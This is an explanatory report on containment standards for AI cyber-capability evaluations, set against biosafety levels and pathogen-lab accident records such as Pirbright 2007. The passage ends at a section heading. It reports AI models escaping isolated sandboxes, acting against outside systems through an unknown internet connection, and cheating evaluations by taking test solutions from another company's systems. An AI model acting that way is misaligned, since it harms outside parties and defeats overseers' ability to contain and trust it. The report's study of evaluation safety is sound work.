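# Containment standards for AI cyber-capability evaluations, and what accidents in pathogen laboratories teach about them

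## Pathogen laboratories and AI cyber evaluations: the background

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A high-containment laboratory is a set of rooms specially built for work with microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in. In both cases, people deliberately handle something harmful to learn what it can do, and they depend on containment, which is the barriers, procedures and monitoring that keep a hazard inside the place where people study it. Biologists have practised containment for decades and have a long record of its failures, while AI developers are newer to it.

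In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models under test had acted against real systems or people outside the test. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection that nobody knew was open. Biosafety has three tools to prevent such failures and learn from them: containment tiers, or sets of requirements matched to the risk of the work; verification audits, which use tests and inspections to check that the claimed containment exists and works; and reports of incidents and near misses.

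### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels (BSLs), each a set of requirements for working practices, equipment and the building. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* sets out the levels. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish the manual, which first came out in 1984. It describes itself as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". Binding law applies to a narrower group, the select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a US list. Laboratories that possess them must register, undergo inspection and report incidents.

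In its training material the CDC gives an example organism for each level:

- BSL-1 is for microbes that do not regularly cause disease in healthy adults, such as a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Staff can work at an open bench and wear coats, gloves or eye protection as needed.
- BSL-2 is for microbes of moderate hazard, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. Staff wear coats and gloves, limit who may enter, sterilise waste with pressurised steam, and carry out any step that might splash or spray inside a ventilated cabinet.
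- BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease through the air, such as *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium behind tuberculosis. Staff handle cultures only in cabinets, often wear respirators, and work in rooms whose ventilation draws air inward.
- BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic microbes, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, whose infections are frequently fatal and may have no vaccine or treatment. Staff work through the gloves of a gas-tight cabinet or wear a sealed suit with its own air supply.

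Each level adds requirements to those of the level below. "High containment" usually means BSL-3 and BSL-4. The trade magazine Lab Manager stresses that a level applies to a piece of work rather than to the microbe itself, because volume, concentration and procedure all change the risk.

Biosafety officers divide physical protections into primary and secondary barriers. Primary barriers sit directly around the microbe or the worker, and include cabinets, suits, gloves and respirators. The most protective cabinet, the Class III, is a sealed box that filters incoming air and filters outgoing air twice. Secondary barriers are part of the building. Airlocks or paired doors separate the laboratory from the corridor, fans hold the rooms at lower pressure than their surroundings, and filters clean the exhaust air. In the highest-level laboratories, a treatment plant also kills microbes in the waste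 water before it reaches the sewer. *Containment Facility Design and Construction*, guidance from the US Federal Select Agent Program, describes ventilation as one of the most effective engineering controls.

Primary barriers mainly protect the person at the bench, while secondary barriers protect everybody else if a primary barrier fails. Engineers also try to make each barrier fail safely. If a BSL-4 suit tears, the higher pressure inside pushes air out, away from the worker's lungs. The laboratory room is kept at a lower pressure than the corridor, so a leaking door seal lets air into the room rather than out of it.

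### How a cyber evaluation works

A language model by itself only produces text. To test it on hacking, evaluators connect it to a program, often called a harness, that runs the model's commands on a computer and sends back the results. The model reads the results and writes its next command, and this loop may repeat hundreds of times. The model can usually use a command line and a programming language, and often the scanners and password-guessing programs that human security testers use.

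The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that evaluators can wipe afterwards. It typically consists of one or more virtual machines joined by a private network. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, normally sit on other servers. So evaluators need to contain a stream of actions, and the crucial property of the sandbox is its outbound access, meaning any path, intended or not, by which the model can reach systems outside it. A sandbox has no equivalent of a laboratory's pressure gradient. If someone forgets a network rule, the default setting determines whether traffic is blocked, and it may well let the traffic through.

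The most common task in an AI cyber evaluation is the capture-the-flag exercise, a format AI evaluators adopted from competitions for human hackers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one. The model is given a fictional scenario, for instance that it is an employee of a made-up company attacking that company's internal systems. It is told that a secret, the flag, is on another machine on the network, and it must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Anthropic ran its first cyber evaluations in February 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 such exercises, and has since added tests in which the model must find previously unreported vulnerabilities.

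A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack exercises, with many machines and sometimes simulated users. An attack on a range has several stages. The model may need to gain access to one machine, steal a password, move to a second machine and take control of a third. Designers make ranges realistic because a model's success against obviously artificial targets is little evidence of how it would perform in a real attack. Realism also makes containment harder. As Anthropic pointed out, a realistic-looking target gives a model no clear evidence that it has left the simulation.

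Scoring is the simplest part. A capture-the-flag exercise has a right answer, so a program can compare the string the model submits with the true flag. On a range, evaluators can count the stages the model completed. Because results vary between attempts, they repeat each task over many runs and report the share that succeed. A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Anthropic's July 2026 review of its past cyber evaluations covered 141,006 runs.

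A correct flag does not show how the model obtained it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI's models took test solutions from another company's systems to cheat on their evaluation. A team will miss this kind of cheating if it looks only at scores and nobody reads the transcripts or network logs. A high score also does not by itself mean that a model is dangerous. CSIS argues that evaluators should ask how much closer the model brings a particular attacker to a particular harm, compared with the tools the attacker already has.

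Outside firms often build these environments and help to run them. Anthropic's partner in the evaluations that went wrong was Irregular. Using partners gives developers more varied tests and an independent view of their models. It also divides responsibility for the sandbox between two organisations, and each may assume that the other has checked the network.

### Why evaluators reduce safeguards and sometimes allow internet access

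A released model has several protections against cyber misuse. It is trained to refuse some requests. The developer also monitors use for signs of abuse and runs classifiers, which are programs that detect and block suspicious requests and answers. In most cyber evaluations, the evaluators switch off or weaken some of these protections, a setting known as reduced safeguards. The extent varies. In the runs that led to Anthropic's three incidents, the models lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

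A model that refuses a task and a model that cannot do it both score zero, and a developer needs to tell them apart. A determined user may find a prompt that gets round the refusal, and a thief who copies the weights can train the refusals away. Evaluators therefore want to know the most that the model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its own practice in October 2024, one shortfall it listed was that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as making several attempts and keeping the best. Developers also use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so testing it with all of the safeguards on would be somewhat circular.

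This argument is sound, and it makes safety depend almost entirely on containment. Anthropic wrote that testing without the release safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Microbiologists can often make an experiment safer by using a weakened strain, but the equivalent choice would spoil a measurement of the upper limit of a model's ability.

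Internet access is harder to justify, and most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations are supposed to run without it. The argument for allowing it is again realism. A human attacker looks up documentation, downloads tools and installs software from public registries, and a model that can't do the same may perform worse in a test than it would when used by a criminal. Evaluators can copy some of that material into the sandbox in advance, but they have to guess what the model will need. After its incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk, without taking a side. CSIS takes a firmer position, at least on the most sensitive targets. It argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real networks and that, after the recent failures, evaluators should not try to make them do so.

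The question becomes more pressing as models improve. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Tuberculosis bacteria do not get better at escaping containment between inspections, but models may. If a sandbox contained last year's model, that is only weak evidence that it will contain this year's.

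### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Comparisons between AI and pathogen research predate the incidents of 2026. Writers on online forums about AI risk had searched the CDC manual for practices to borrow. They suggested matching precautions to each model's risk, publishing a summary of each model's hazards as the manual does for individual pathogens, and repeating risk assessments as the work goes on. They also noted that laboratory staff have a personal reason to follow advice, because they can catch the disease they study. AI staff don't face that risk, so rules for them may need the force of law.

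The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "modeled loosely after" the biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed some ability to act autonomously. As in biosafety, each level added requirements to those of the level below. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models.

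The policy left ASL-4 and above undefined because those levels were for systems that nobody had yet built, whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist. In February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy, it explained that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low. But passing the tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. The company also feared that no single developer could meet the requirements it had sketched for the higher levels.

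*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and periodic Risk Reports, with outside review in some circumstances, instead of using fixed levels backed by a commitment to pause. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July keeps the level names only as labels for safeguards already in place. For future models, the company has dropped fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low.

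Biosafety guidance has also come to rely less on numbered levels. According to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, the manual's fourth edition covers BSL-2 and BSL-3 topics under "heightened control measures" and BSL-4 under "maximum containment measures". People who propose numbered tiers for AI because biology uses them should know that biologists have reconsidered them.

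The argument at Anthropic has since moved to the reports and to a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examined one of the reports in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Days later the company declared the threshold met. It based the decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Pathogen laboratories seldom have to set precautions for microbes they expect to isolate but have not yet isolated.

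On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). His accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outside assessors with access much like an employee's.

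All of these measures govern how companies develop and release models. Containing the test itself is a different problem. The 2023 policy used "containment" to mean the measures a company needed before it could store a model's weights, and most of them were defences against theft. The policy listed a model escaping during internal use among the risks, but its ASL-3 safeguards were chiefly hardening security against attackers, dividing up access to training secrets and testing for the next level. A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still run the model in a sandbox with an open internet connection. After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that evaluation environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system that runs its models.

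## What the record of laboratory accidents shows and what it leaves out

Before AI developers copy rules from biosafety, they need some idea of how pathogen laboratories fail in practice. The first review of laboratory accidents appeared in 1915, but the evidence is still patchy. Later figures come partly from researchers who collect published accounts and partly from regulators who count what laboratories must report. Published accounts describe single accidents in useful detail but don't show how many others went unpublished. Regulators' counts are more consistent, but each covers one country and sometimes only a short list of pathogens.

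### Where the evidence comes from

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched a database of medical papers and three online collections of incident reports. They found 94 usable reports covering 309 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal. They separately listed 16 accidental escapes, in which a pathogen got past a containment barrier. About 77% of the infections happened in the United States, probably because Americans publish more about their accidents. Nine online articles reported 166 of the infections, more than the 85 journal papers combined.

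Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues later extended the period to 2024 in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* and found 250 reports of 712 infections. Three extra years can hardly explain more than a doubling. Either the first search missed many cases or the second counted cases that the first had excluded.

*Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023) is a policy paper on the earlier review, published by the think tank Chatham House. Harper also co-wrote the review, and the policy paper has no incident data of its own. People sometimes cite the two as separate studies that agree, which counts the same 309 infections twice.

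In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) looked for events, including deliberate releases, that involved pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. They drew on earlier lists, press stories and government documents, without a systematic search, and found 71 events. Another team's review of the medical literature had found only three of these. Twenty-eight of the 71 events fall in 2003 to 2006, the years for which a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested safety records from American universities. Research on dangerous pathogens also grew quickly after 2001, so some of the cluster may reflect a real increase, but Manheim and Lewis think earlier years show fewer events mostly because records are missing.

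The Federal Select Agent Program, a US regulator, counts thefts, losses and releases of select agents. A release can be a leak past the primary barriers or any event that exposes a worker, such as a needle prick or an animal bite. The program's report for 2024 lists nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. The program states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. But Manheim and Lewis list a University of Chicago researcher who died in 2009 of plague, which is caused by a select agent. The program exempts some weakened strains, which may explain the discrepancy.

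Much American research involves no select agents and so falls outside this system. Federal policy generally does not cover such research when it is privately funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

Canada has a broader reporting requirement, under which every facility licensed to handle human pathogens of risk group 2 or above must report exposures. Risk groups, unlike biosafety levels, rank the microbes themselves, from 1 to 4. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) counted 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024, which affected 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections.

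These collections don't count the same thing. From 2016 to 2024 the Canadian system recorded 507 exposure incidents and 14 confirmed infections, or about one infection for every 36 exposure incidents. A review that counts only infections therefore leaves out nearly all the containment failures that exposed workers. It also leaves out near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but didn't. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *New publication on exposure and non-exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022* gives 361 exposure incidents and 355 in which nobody was exposed. Harmless failures are presumably far more common than exposures, so many probably go unreported or fall outside the duty to report.

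### The causes on record

The worldwide review and the Canadian system both break accidents down by cause and rank procedural failures first, but they differ on nearly everything else. The Canadian column adds up to more than 100% because one incident can have several causes.

| Cause | Share of 309 infections (Blacksell and colleagues) | Share of 71 exposure incidents (Tran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
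| Procedure not followed, wrong or missing | 69% | 31% |
| Needles and other sharps | 7% | 24% |
| Spills | 7% | 23% |
| Protective equipment unsuitable or faulty | under procedure | 23% |
| Other loss of containment | no category | 13% |
| Equipment failed, wrong or misused | no category | 11% |
| Splashes, broken vials and bites | 3% | no single category |
| Other | no category | 15% |
| Unknown or not stated | 13% | 6% |

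The written descriptions behind the Canadian figures are more informative than the percentages. Staff pricked themselves while recapping needles or cut themselves on broken tubes. Fan motors in safety cabinets failed. Workers usually wore gloves and coats but often left off masks and eye protection. In many of the procedural cases, a technician opened or examined a culture plate on an open bench without knowing that it held one of the more dangerous organisms.

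The table has no line for poor training because the Canadian system treats it as a root cause, which investigators record separately from the type of event. They cited equipment as a root cause in 34% of the incidents, training in 32%, and management and oversight in 28%. Equipment accounts for only 11% in the list of event types. The two equipment figures can differ because a cabinet, for example, can contribute to an accident without being what visibly went wrong.

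Neither scheme has a category for failed inactivation, meaning a treatment that should have killed a pathogen so that people could handle it with less protection. At least four of the 16 escapes in the worldwide review involved failed inactivation or something close to it: the SARS infections in Beijing in 2004, the foot-and-mouth outbreak near Pirbright in England in 2007, the live anthrax that a US military laboratory shipped until 2015, and the release of *Brucella* bacteria in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The reviewers attributed the Pirbright outbreak to engineering and the other three to procedural errors. A reader of the percentages could not tell that people in all four cases were relying on a treatment that had not worked.

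### How coding decides the share of human error

Ross and Harper write that most laboratory accidents "are caused by avoidable human error". Their claim rests on the 69% figure in the worldwide review, and that figure depends heavily on how the reviewers classified their cases.

Their definitions made it easier to classify an infection as a procedural error than as a needlestick or a splash. They required clear evidence of a needlestick or splash, but only an "identified or suspected" breach of procedure, so doubtful cases could easily be counted as procedural errors. The category also included inadequate training and the choice of the wrong protective equipment. If a student became infected because her university had never taught her to use a safety cabinet, her infection would count as a procedural error, and a policy summary would then report it as human error.

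One species of bacterium also dominates the total. *Salmonella* Typhimurium accounts for 154 of the 309 infections, and the reviewers coded 150 of these as procedural errors. Most belong to a single outbreak of 109 cases in American teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 states, a few of them relatives of people who worked or studied there. The reviewers presumably gave the outbreak one cause as a block. Without this species, procedural errors cause 64 of the remaining 155 infections, or 41%. (Spills have the same weakness: 21 of the 22 infections from spills involved another salmonella.)

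Ross and Harper describe the 69% as a share of the "known causes", but it is a share of all the cases, including 41 whose cause was unknown or not stated. Excluding those 41 cases, the share would be 80%.

The Canadian data give a still wider spread. Investigators cited "human factors", which covers both honest mistakes and deliberate short cuts, in 44 of the 71 incidents (62%). But they usually named more than one root cause per incident, so human factors make up 26% of the 167 citations. The categories also overlap. If a worker ignored written instructions, investigators could record a violation under human factors or a document that staff did not follow under operating procedures.

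Other reviews reach different conclusions. Manheim and Lewis quote one that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. Blacksell and colleagues cite a survey of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in which most incidents involved faulty infrastructure or equipment, although the survey still identified poor practice as the most likely underlying cause.

The label matters because it affects the choice of remedy. People are likely to respond to human error with more training and stricter supervision, to a wrong or missing procedure by rewriting it, and to a failed fan with maintenance and an alarm. Ross and Harper themselves want investigators to look at managers who ignore workers' concerns or make people afraid to report. Anyone who investigates an accident in an AI evaluation will face the same choice of label. If an engineer forgets to block a network route, the investigator can cite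 the engineer's mistake, the decision to use a system that leaves the route open by default, or both.

### Rates and their denominators

A count of accidents means little without a denominator, the amount of work that produced them. The denominator is usually missing, and the American figures for 2024 show what can go wrong even when a source appears to supply it.

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024 and received 273 reports of releases. Registered institutions reported 83 of these, or about 0.36 per institution. The other 190 reports came from unregistered laboratories, typically clinical ones that found a select agent in a sample they were testing. Dividing all 273 reports by the 230 registered institutions gives about 1.2 per institution, which overstates their rate.

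Institutions vary in size, so the number of people may be a better denominator. The program had approved 8,902 people to handle select agents, which gives 83 ÷ 8,902, or 9.3 releases per 1,000 approved people per year. This rate is still rough, because some of them work with live cultures every day and others seldom enter the laboratory. Hours of work, or the number of times somebody used a needle or opened a culture, would be better still, but the program doesn't publish those figures.

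The problem is worse for unregistered laboratories, since nobody counts the clinical laboratories that might one day receive a dangerous sample. One could instead divide the number of releases by the number of times a laboratory identified a select agent. The 1,484 identifications reported in 2024 give a rate of 13 releases per 100. But unregistered laboratories filed only about 360 of those reports themselves, and counting only those gives 53 per 100. Neither rate is clearly right, because the laboratory that handles a sample may not be the one that identifies what is in it.

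Canada calculates incident rates per licence. In 2024, private companies held 523 of the 1,052 licences and reported six incidents, while public health laboratories held 42 and reported 11, a rate about 23 times as high. Companies may be safer, handle less dangerous material or report less, and a count of licences is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Tran and colleagues list the lack of data on the size of each workforce as a limitation.

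Incident rates are easier to calculate for cyber evaluations than for laboratory work, because software can log every attempt, while no laboratory has a comparable record of how often its staff recapped a needle. Anthropic could therefore compare its three incidents with the exact number of runs it had reviewed.

### When only some accidents are reported

Under-reporting makes the rates even more uncertain. If laboratories report a fraction *f* of their incidents, the true number is the reported number divided by *f*. The registered American institutions reported 83 releases in 2024, or 9.3 per 1,000 approved people. If they reported half of their releases, the true figures would be 166 releases and 19 per 1,000; if they reported a tenth, 830 and 93.

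Nobody knows what share of laboratory incidents is reported. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) argues that reporting of select agent incidents is probably high, because the rules are strict and the FBI helps to enforce them. But Manheim and Lewis point out that many of the incidents the Sunshine Project uncovered for 2003 to 2006 do not appear in the select agent reports for those years. Reporting may have improved since then, but it would be unwise to assume that nearly all incidents are reported. Tran and colleagues say they cannot estimate the scale of under-reporting in Canada.

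Canada's surveillance data give some indication of how much the published literature misses. The worldwide review found three laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2000 to 2021, but the national surveillance system confirmed seven between 2016 and 2020 alone. At that rate, there would have been about 30 over the full period, and the review would have found one in ten. This is a rough extrapolation from very small numbers, and Canada has unusually good records.

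Older surveys also suggest that researchers find more infections when they ask laboratories about them. In 1951 Sulkin and Pike surveyed around 5,000 American laboratories and identified 1,342 infections, over four times as many as Blacksell and colleagues found in two decades of publications worldwide. Laboratories have probably become safer since 1951, but Ross and Harper acknowledge that the methods differ too much for anyone to infer a trend from the two totals.

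Trends within one reporting system can also mislead, because the share of incidents that laboratories report can change. Canada's reported rate rose from 61.5 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2023 to 67.5 in 2024. An increase in the share reported from 50% to 55% would be enough to produce that rise. The Canadian regulator had been running webinars and courses on how to report, so such an increase is quite possible.

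The Bulletin's supplement argues, more hopefully, that low reporting distorts the number of accidents but hardly affects the percentage due to human error. If laboratories report half of the accidents of each type, for example, the percentage stays the same. But this works only if they report every type at the same rate, and there is good reason to think they don't. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers expect blame for accidents even when they took proper precautions. A worker who made a mistake alone can keep quiet about it, while an equipment failure, such as a broken fan, is harder to hide and less embarrassing to report.

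Uneven reporting could considerably distort the Canadian figures, in which human factors appear in 44 of 71 incidents, or 62%. If laboratories are half as likely to report an incident that involves human factors as one that doesn't, the true ratio would be 88 to 27, and the share with human factors would be 77%. If they are twice as likely to report such incidents, the true share would be 45%.

An accident's severity also affects whether it enters the record. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a World Bank chapter by Williams, Lewis and colleagues, explains that very small accidents may go unnoticed, while very large outbreaks are hard to trace to a source and give the people responsible strong reasons to conceal it. The surviving evidence leans towards accidents of moderate severity, in fairly open countries, with pathogens that nobody could plausibly have caught outside a laboratory.

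### Lanzhou, 2019

In mid-2019, a brucellosis vaccine plant in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and live *Brucella* bacteria escaped into the open air in its waste gas. Brucellosis is a livestock disease that also infects people. Blacksell and colleagues put the number of infections at 10,528. A news report from November 2020, one of their sources, had given just over 6,000, so the number of known infections was still growing more than a year after the accident.

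Lanzhou is one of the 16 escapes in the worldwide review's table, or 6% of them, but it accounts for 99.8% of the recorded human infections. The other 15 escapes caused at most 23 infections between them. The average escape infected about 660 people with Lanzhou included and fewer than two without it, and neither average describes any actual escape. The review's headline figure of 309 infections excludes these people because it covers only staff and students infected in laboratories.

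Such an accident would also barely change the incident rate. Had it happened in Canada in 2024, the national rate would have risen from 67.5 to 68.4 incidents per 1,000 licences, while the number of people affected would have risen from 132 to more than 10,000.

Decisions about what to include can also hide accidents. Manheim and Lewis left out most laboratory brucellosis because they judged its impact far more limited than that of the events they wanted to study. That was sensible for the cases that fill the medical literature, in which a single technician is infected. But the period they studied ended in 2016, and in 2019 Brucella bacteria caused what may be the largest laboratory accident on record.

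The reviewers coded the cause as procedural error, which is fair but incomplete. Somebody had to buy the disinfectant and check the stock, and a test of the waste gas could have found living bacteria regardless of the disinfectant's expiry date. The code doesn't help a designer choose between better stock control and a monitor on the exhaust. It also doesn't show that the accident was so large because a single fault affected all the gas passing through that treatment, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An error in a network setting shared by every run of a cyber evaluation could likewise affect them all.

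Recorded accident rates depend on how events are classified. Williams and colleagues quote a crude historical rate of 1.73 exposure events a year, which is the average of the 71 events in Manheim and Lewis over 41 years. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded 273 releases in one country in a single year. Both figures describe failures with dangerous pathogens, and they differ almost entirely because of what people chose to count and were able to find out.

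### Which findings can guide design

The safest conclusions from the accident record are those that unreported incidents could only strengthen. One is that containment fails regularly even in laboratories that follow the rules. In 2024 inspectors made 196 visits under the select agent program, which judged most of its 230 institutions compliant. Those institutions still reported 83 releases. Anyone designing containment for a cyber evaluation should therefore expect individual barriers to fail sometimes, and should provide a second barrier and a way to detect when the first has failed.

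It is also well established that people get exposed before they know what they are handling. The Canadian incidents on open benches and the 190 American releases at unregistered laboratories both support this, and they come from separate reporting systems with different rules. Cyber evaluators face the same problem because they run the test to find out how capable the model is, so they have to choose the containment before they have the result.

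The record also firmly shows that staff can rely for some time on a treatment or barrier that does not work. There are too few well-documented cases to say how common this is, but they are enough to justify testing barriers directly. Lanzhou is a single event, but it shows that even a small number of incidents can cause enormous harm, which a standard that tracked only the number of incidents would miss.

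The accident figures in these sources are too weak to forecast an accident rate for AI evaluations, or to show that laboratories have become safer, that companies are safer than public laboratories, or that human error causes an exact percentage of accidents. Only three of the 309 infections in the worldwide review involved the most dangerous pathogens, but that doesn't prove that BSL-4 precautions work, because very few people handle those pathogens.

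The evidence is weakest on which precautions prevent accidents, the question that matters most to anyone writing a standard. Williams and colleagues found no data comparing the effectiveness of different measures, and they note that guidance tends to rely on expert opinion or on analogies with aviation and nuclear power. Ross and Harper add that many biosafety measures in use today have no evidence behind them. AI developers who adopt a biosafety measure are therefore relying mostly on expert judgement, and they would need to use their own logs to find out whether it works for them.

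## Leaks through shared services: Pirbright in 2007 and OpenAI in 2026

The worldwide review of laboratory accidents reasonably attributed the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak near Pirbright to engineering. The virus most likely escaped through a drain, and investigators found no fault in the laboratories' air filters or pressure controls.

No containment area is completely closed. A laboratory has to get rid of waste water, and a sandbox has to bring in software. These connections cross the main barrier, and several users often share one. In 2026 OpenAI's models reached the internet through a service that supplied software to many sandboxes.

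### One drain for two laboratories

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. Britain's 2001 outbreak cost the government more than £3 billion and led to the slaughter of over four million animals, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, a review for the prime minister (Anderson, 2008). British rules put the virus in the strictest of four containment categories for animal pathogens. Only two British organisations had licences to work with it, and both were at Pirbright in Surrey.

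The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, owned the Pirbright site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health, which studied livestock diseases. The institute sublet part of the site to Merial, a vaccine maker, and a small firm, Stabilitech, worked in the institute's laboratories. Defra, the environment ministry, licensed and inspected the work and was also the institute's main customer. This could look like a conflict of interest, according to *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007).

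The institute mostly handled small volumes of virus in safety cabinets, while Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres. Both sent their liquid waste through the same pipes. Staff first treated the waste with a disinfectant, which at Merial was citric acid. Pumps then pushed Merial's waste uphill to a manhole on the institute's land, from which it ran downhill to the institute's treatment plant. The plant added caustic soda, held the waste for 24 hours at a strongly alkaline pH of 12, and released it to the sewer. Because the disinfectant might leave some live virus, Defra counted the pipes between the laboratories and the plant as part of the highest level of containment.

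Merial's waste could have carried a lot of live virus into the drain even after treatment. The company's site director told Spratt that perhaps 10% of the virus stayed in the cell debris separated from each batch, and Merial grew two batches in July 2007. Spratt calculated that even if citric acid destroyed 99.99% of the virus in the debris from both, about a billion infectious units would still have entered the drain. That implies about 10 trillion units before treatment, so if the acid destroyed only 99%, about 100 billion would have entered the drain. Nobody had tested how well citric acid worked in such thick waste. The institute's waste contained almost no live virus after disinfection, mainly because it had contained so little before.

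The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, led the technical investigation and announced its conclusions in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). Its surveyors found misaligned joints, tree roots, corrosion and poorly sealed manholes. According to Spratt, these faults would not have been a major concern in an ordinary drain. But this drain was supposed to contain live virus. The Irish Times' *Drains blamed for UK foot-and-mouth* quotes HSE's chief executive: "It was absolutely essential that this pipework was fully contained, and it was not."

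People on the site had worried about the pipes for years. Spratt found that the institute, Merial, Defra and the research council had exchanged letters about replacing them since 2003. The four organisations could not agree on the cost, the specification or how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and changing plans for a £121 million redevelopment of the site delayed the work further.

Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus entered the drain, but the institute's biosafety officer, whose employer managed the shared system, did not know this. The Defra official who regulated the site did know, and told Anderson that he had trusted the treatment plant at the end of the pipe to kill the virus. It was reasonable to trust the plant, but he had not accounted for virus leaking out before it got there. Defra never formally escalated the danger, and accepted it as a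 "tacit risk".

Merial's licence required chemical treatment that left the virus "no longer infectious". Yet HSE judged that the company had met its duty to pre-treat its waste, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). These are consistent only if everyone regarded the citric acid as a first stage and relied on the drain and the plant to deal with any virus that survived it. Defra had described roughly this arrangement in a 2004 letter to Merial.

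### What the investigators proved at Pirbright

On 2 August 2007 a Surrey farmer reported sick cattle, and tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease the next day. Within hours the government banned livestock movements across Great Britain. Vets found a second infected farm on 6 August. The chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but there was another case four days later. By the end of September the disease had reached eight farms, and the authorities had slaughtered 2,160 animals. Anderson put the cost to Defra and its animal health agency at about £47 million, which excludes the losses of farmers who could not sell or export their stock.

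The link to Pirbright is close to certain. The virus was a laboratory strain that scientists did not believe was circulating in nature, and both the institute and Merial were using it when the first cattle caught it. Genetic sequencing could not show which of them it came from, because the outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions and from one of the institute's stocks at six. HSE's survey also showed that the pipes were defective.

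The rest of the explanation is a judgement about what most likely happened. Merial discharged debris from its first batch on 22 and 23 July and from its second on 25 and 26 July. HSE and Spratt thought that live virus leaked from the pipes or overflowed from a manhole, and that builders' vehicles carried contaminated soil off the site and past the first farm. Several facts support this. It had rained exceptionally hard around 20 July, contractors dug a trench directly above the pipe between 24 and 26 July, and cameras recorded about 1,000 vehicle movements during the likely infection period. The Scientist quoted HSE's chief executive as saying that movements of people and vehicles "were not adequately controlled". But there was no experimental evidence that live virus had entered the pipe or contaminated the ground around it, and Spratt warned that the cause might never be established.

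The main rival explanation was that the wind had carried the virus. On 23 July it blew towards the farms for about 14 hours, and Merial was spinning a batch in a centrifuge that day, which can create airborne droplets. Spratt still considered this route very unlikely, because the droplets would have had to escape the equipment and pass through two sets of filters, and inspectors found no fault in either. The possibility that a worker had carried the virus out was harder to exclude, because nobody monitored the compulsory showers or checked that staff stayed away from farms afterwards.

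The drain explanation also has a weakness. If Merial's waste contained live virus and the pipes leaked, the leak had probably gone on for months or years without causing an outbreak. Spratt therefore suggested that something unusual, such as the rain or an overflowing manhole, had brought the virus to the surface in July. If he was right, the earlier years without an outbreak were very little evidence that the pipes were sound.

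### OpenAI's package service

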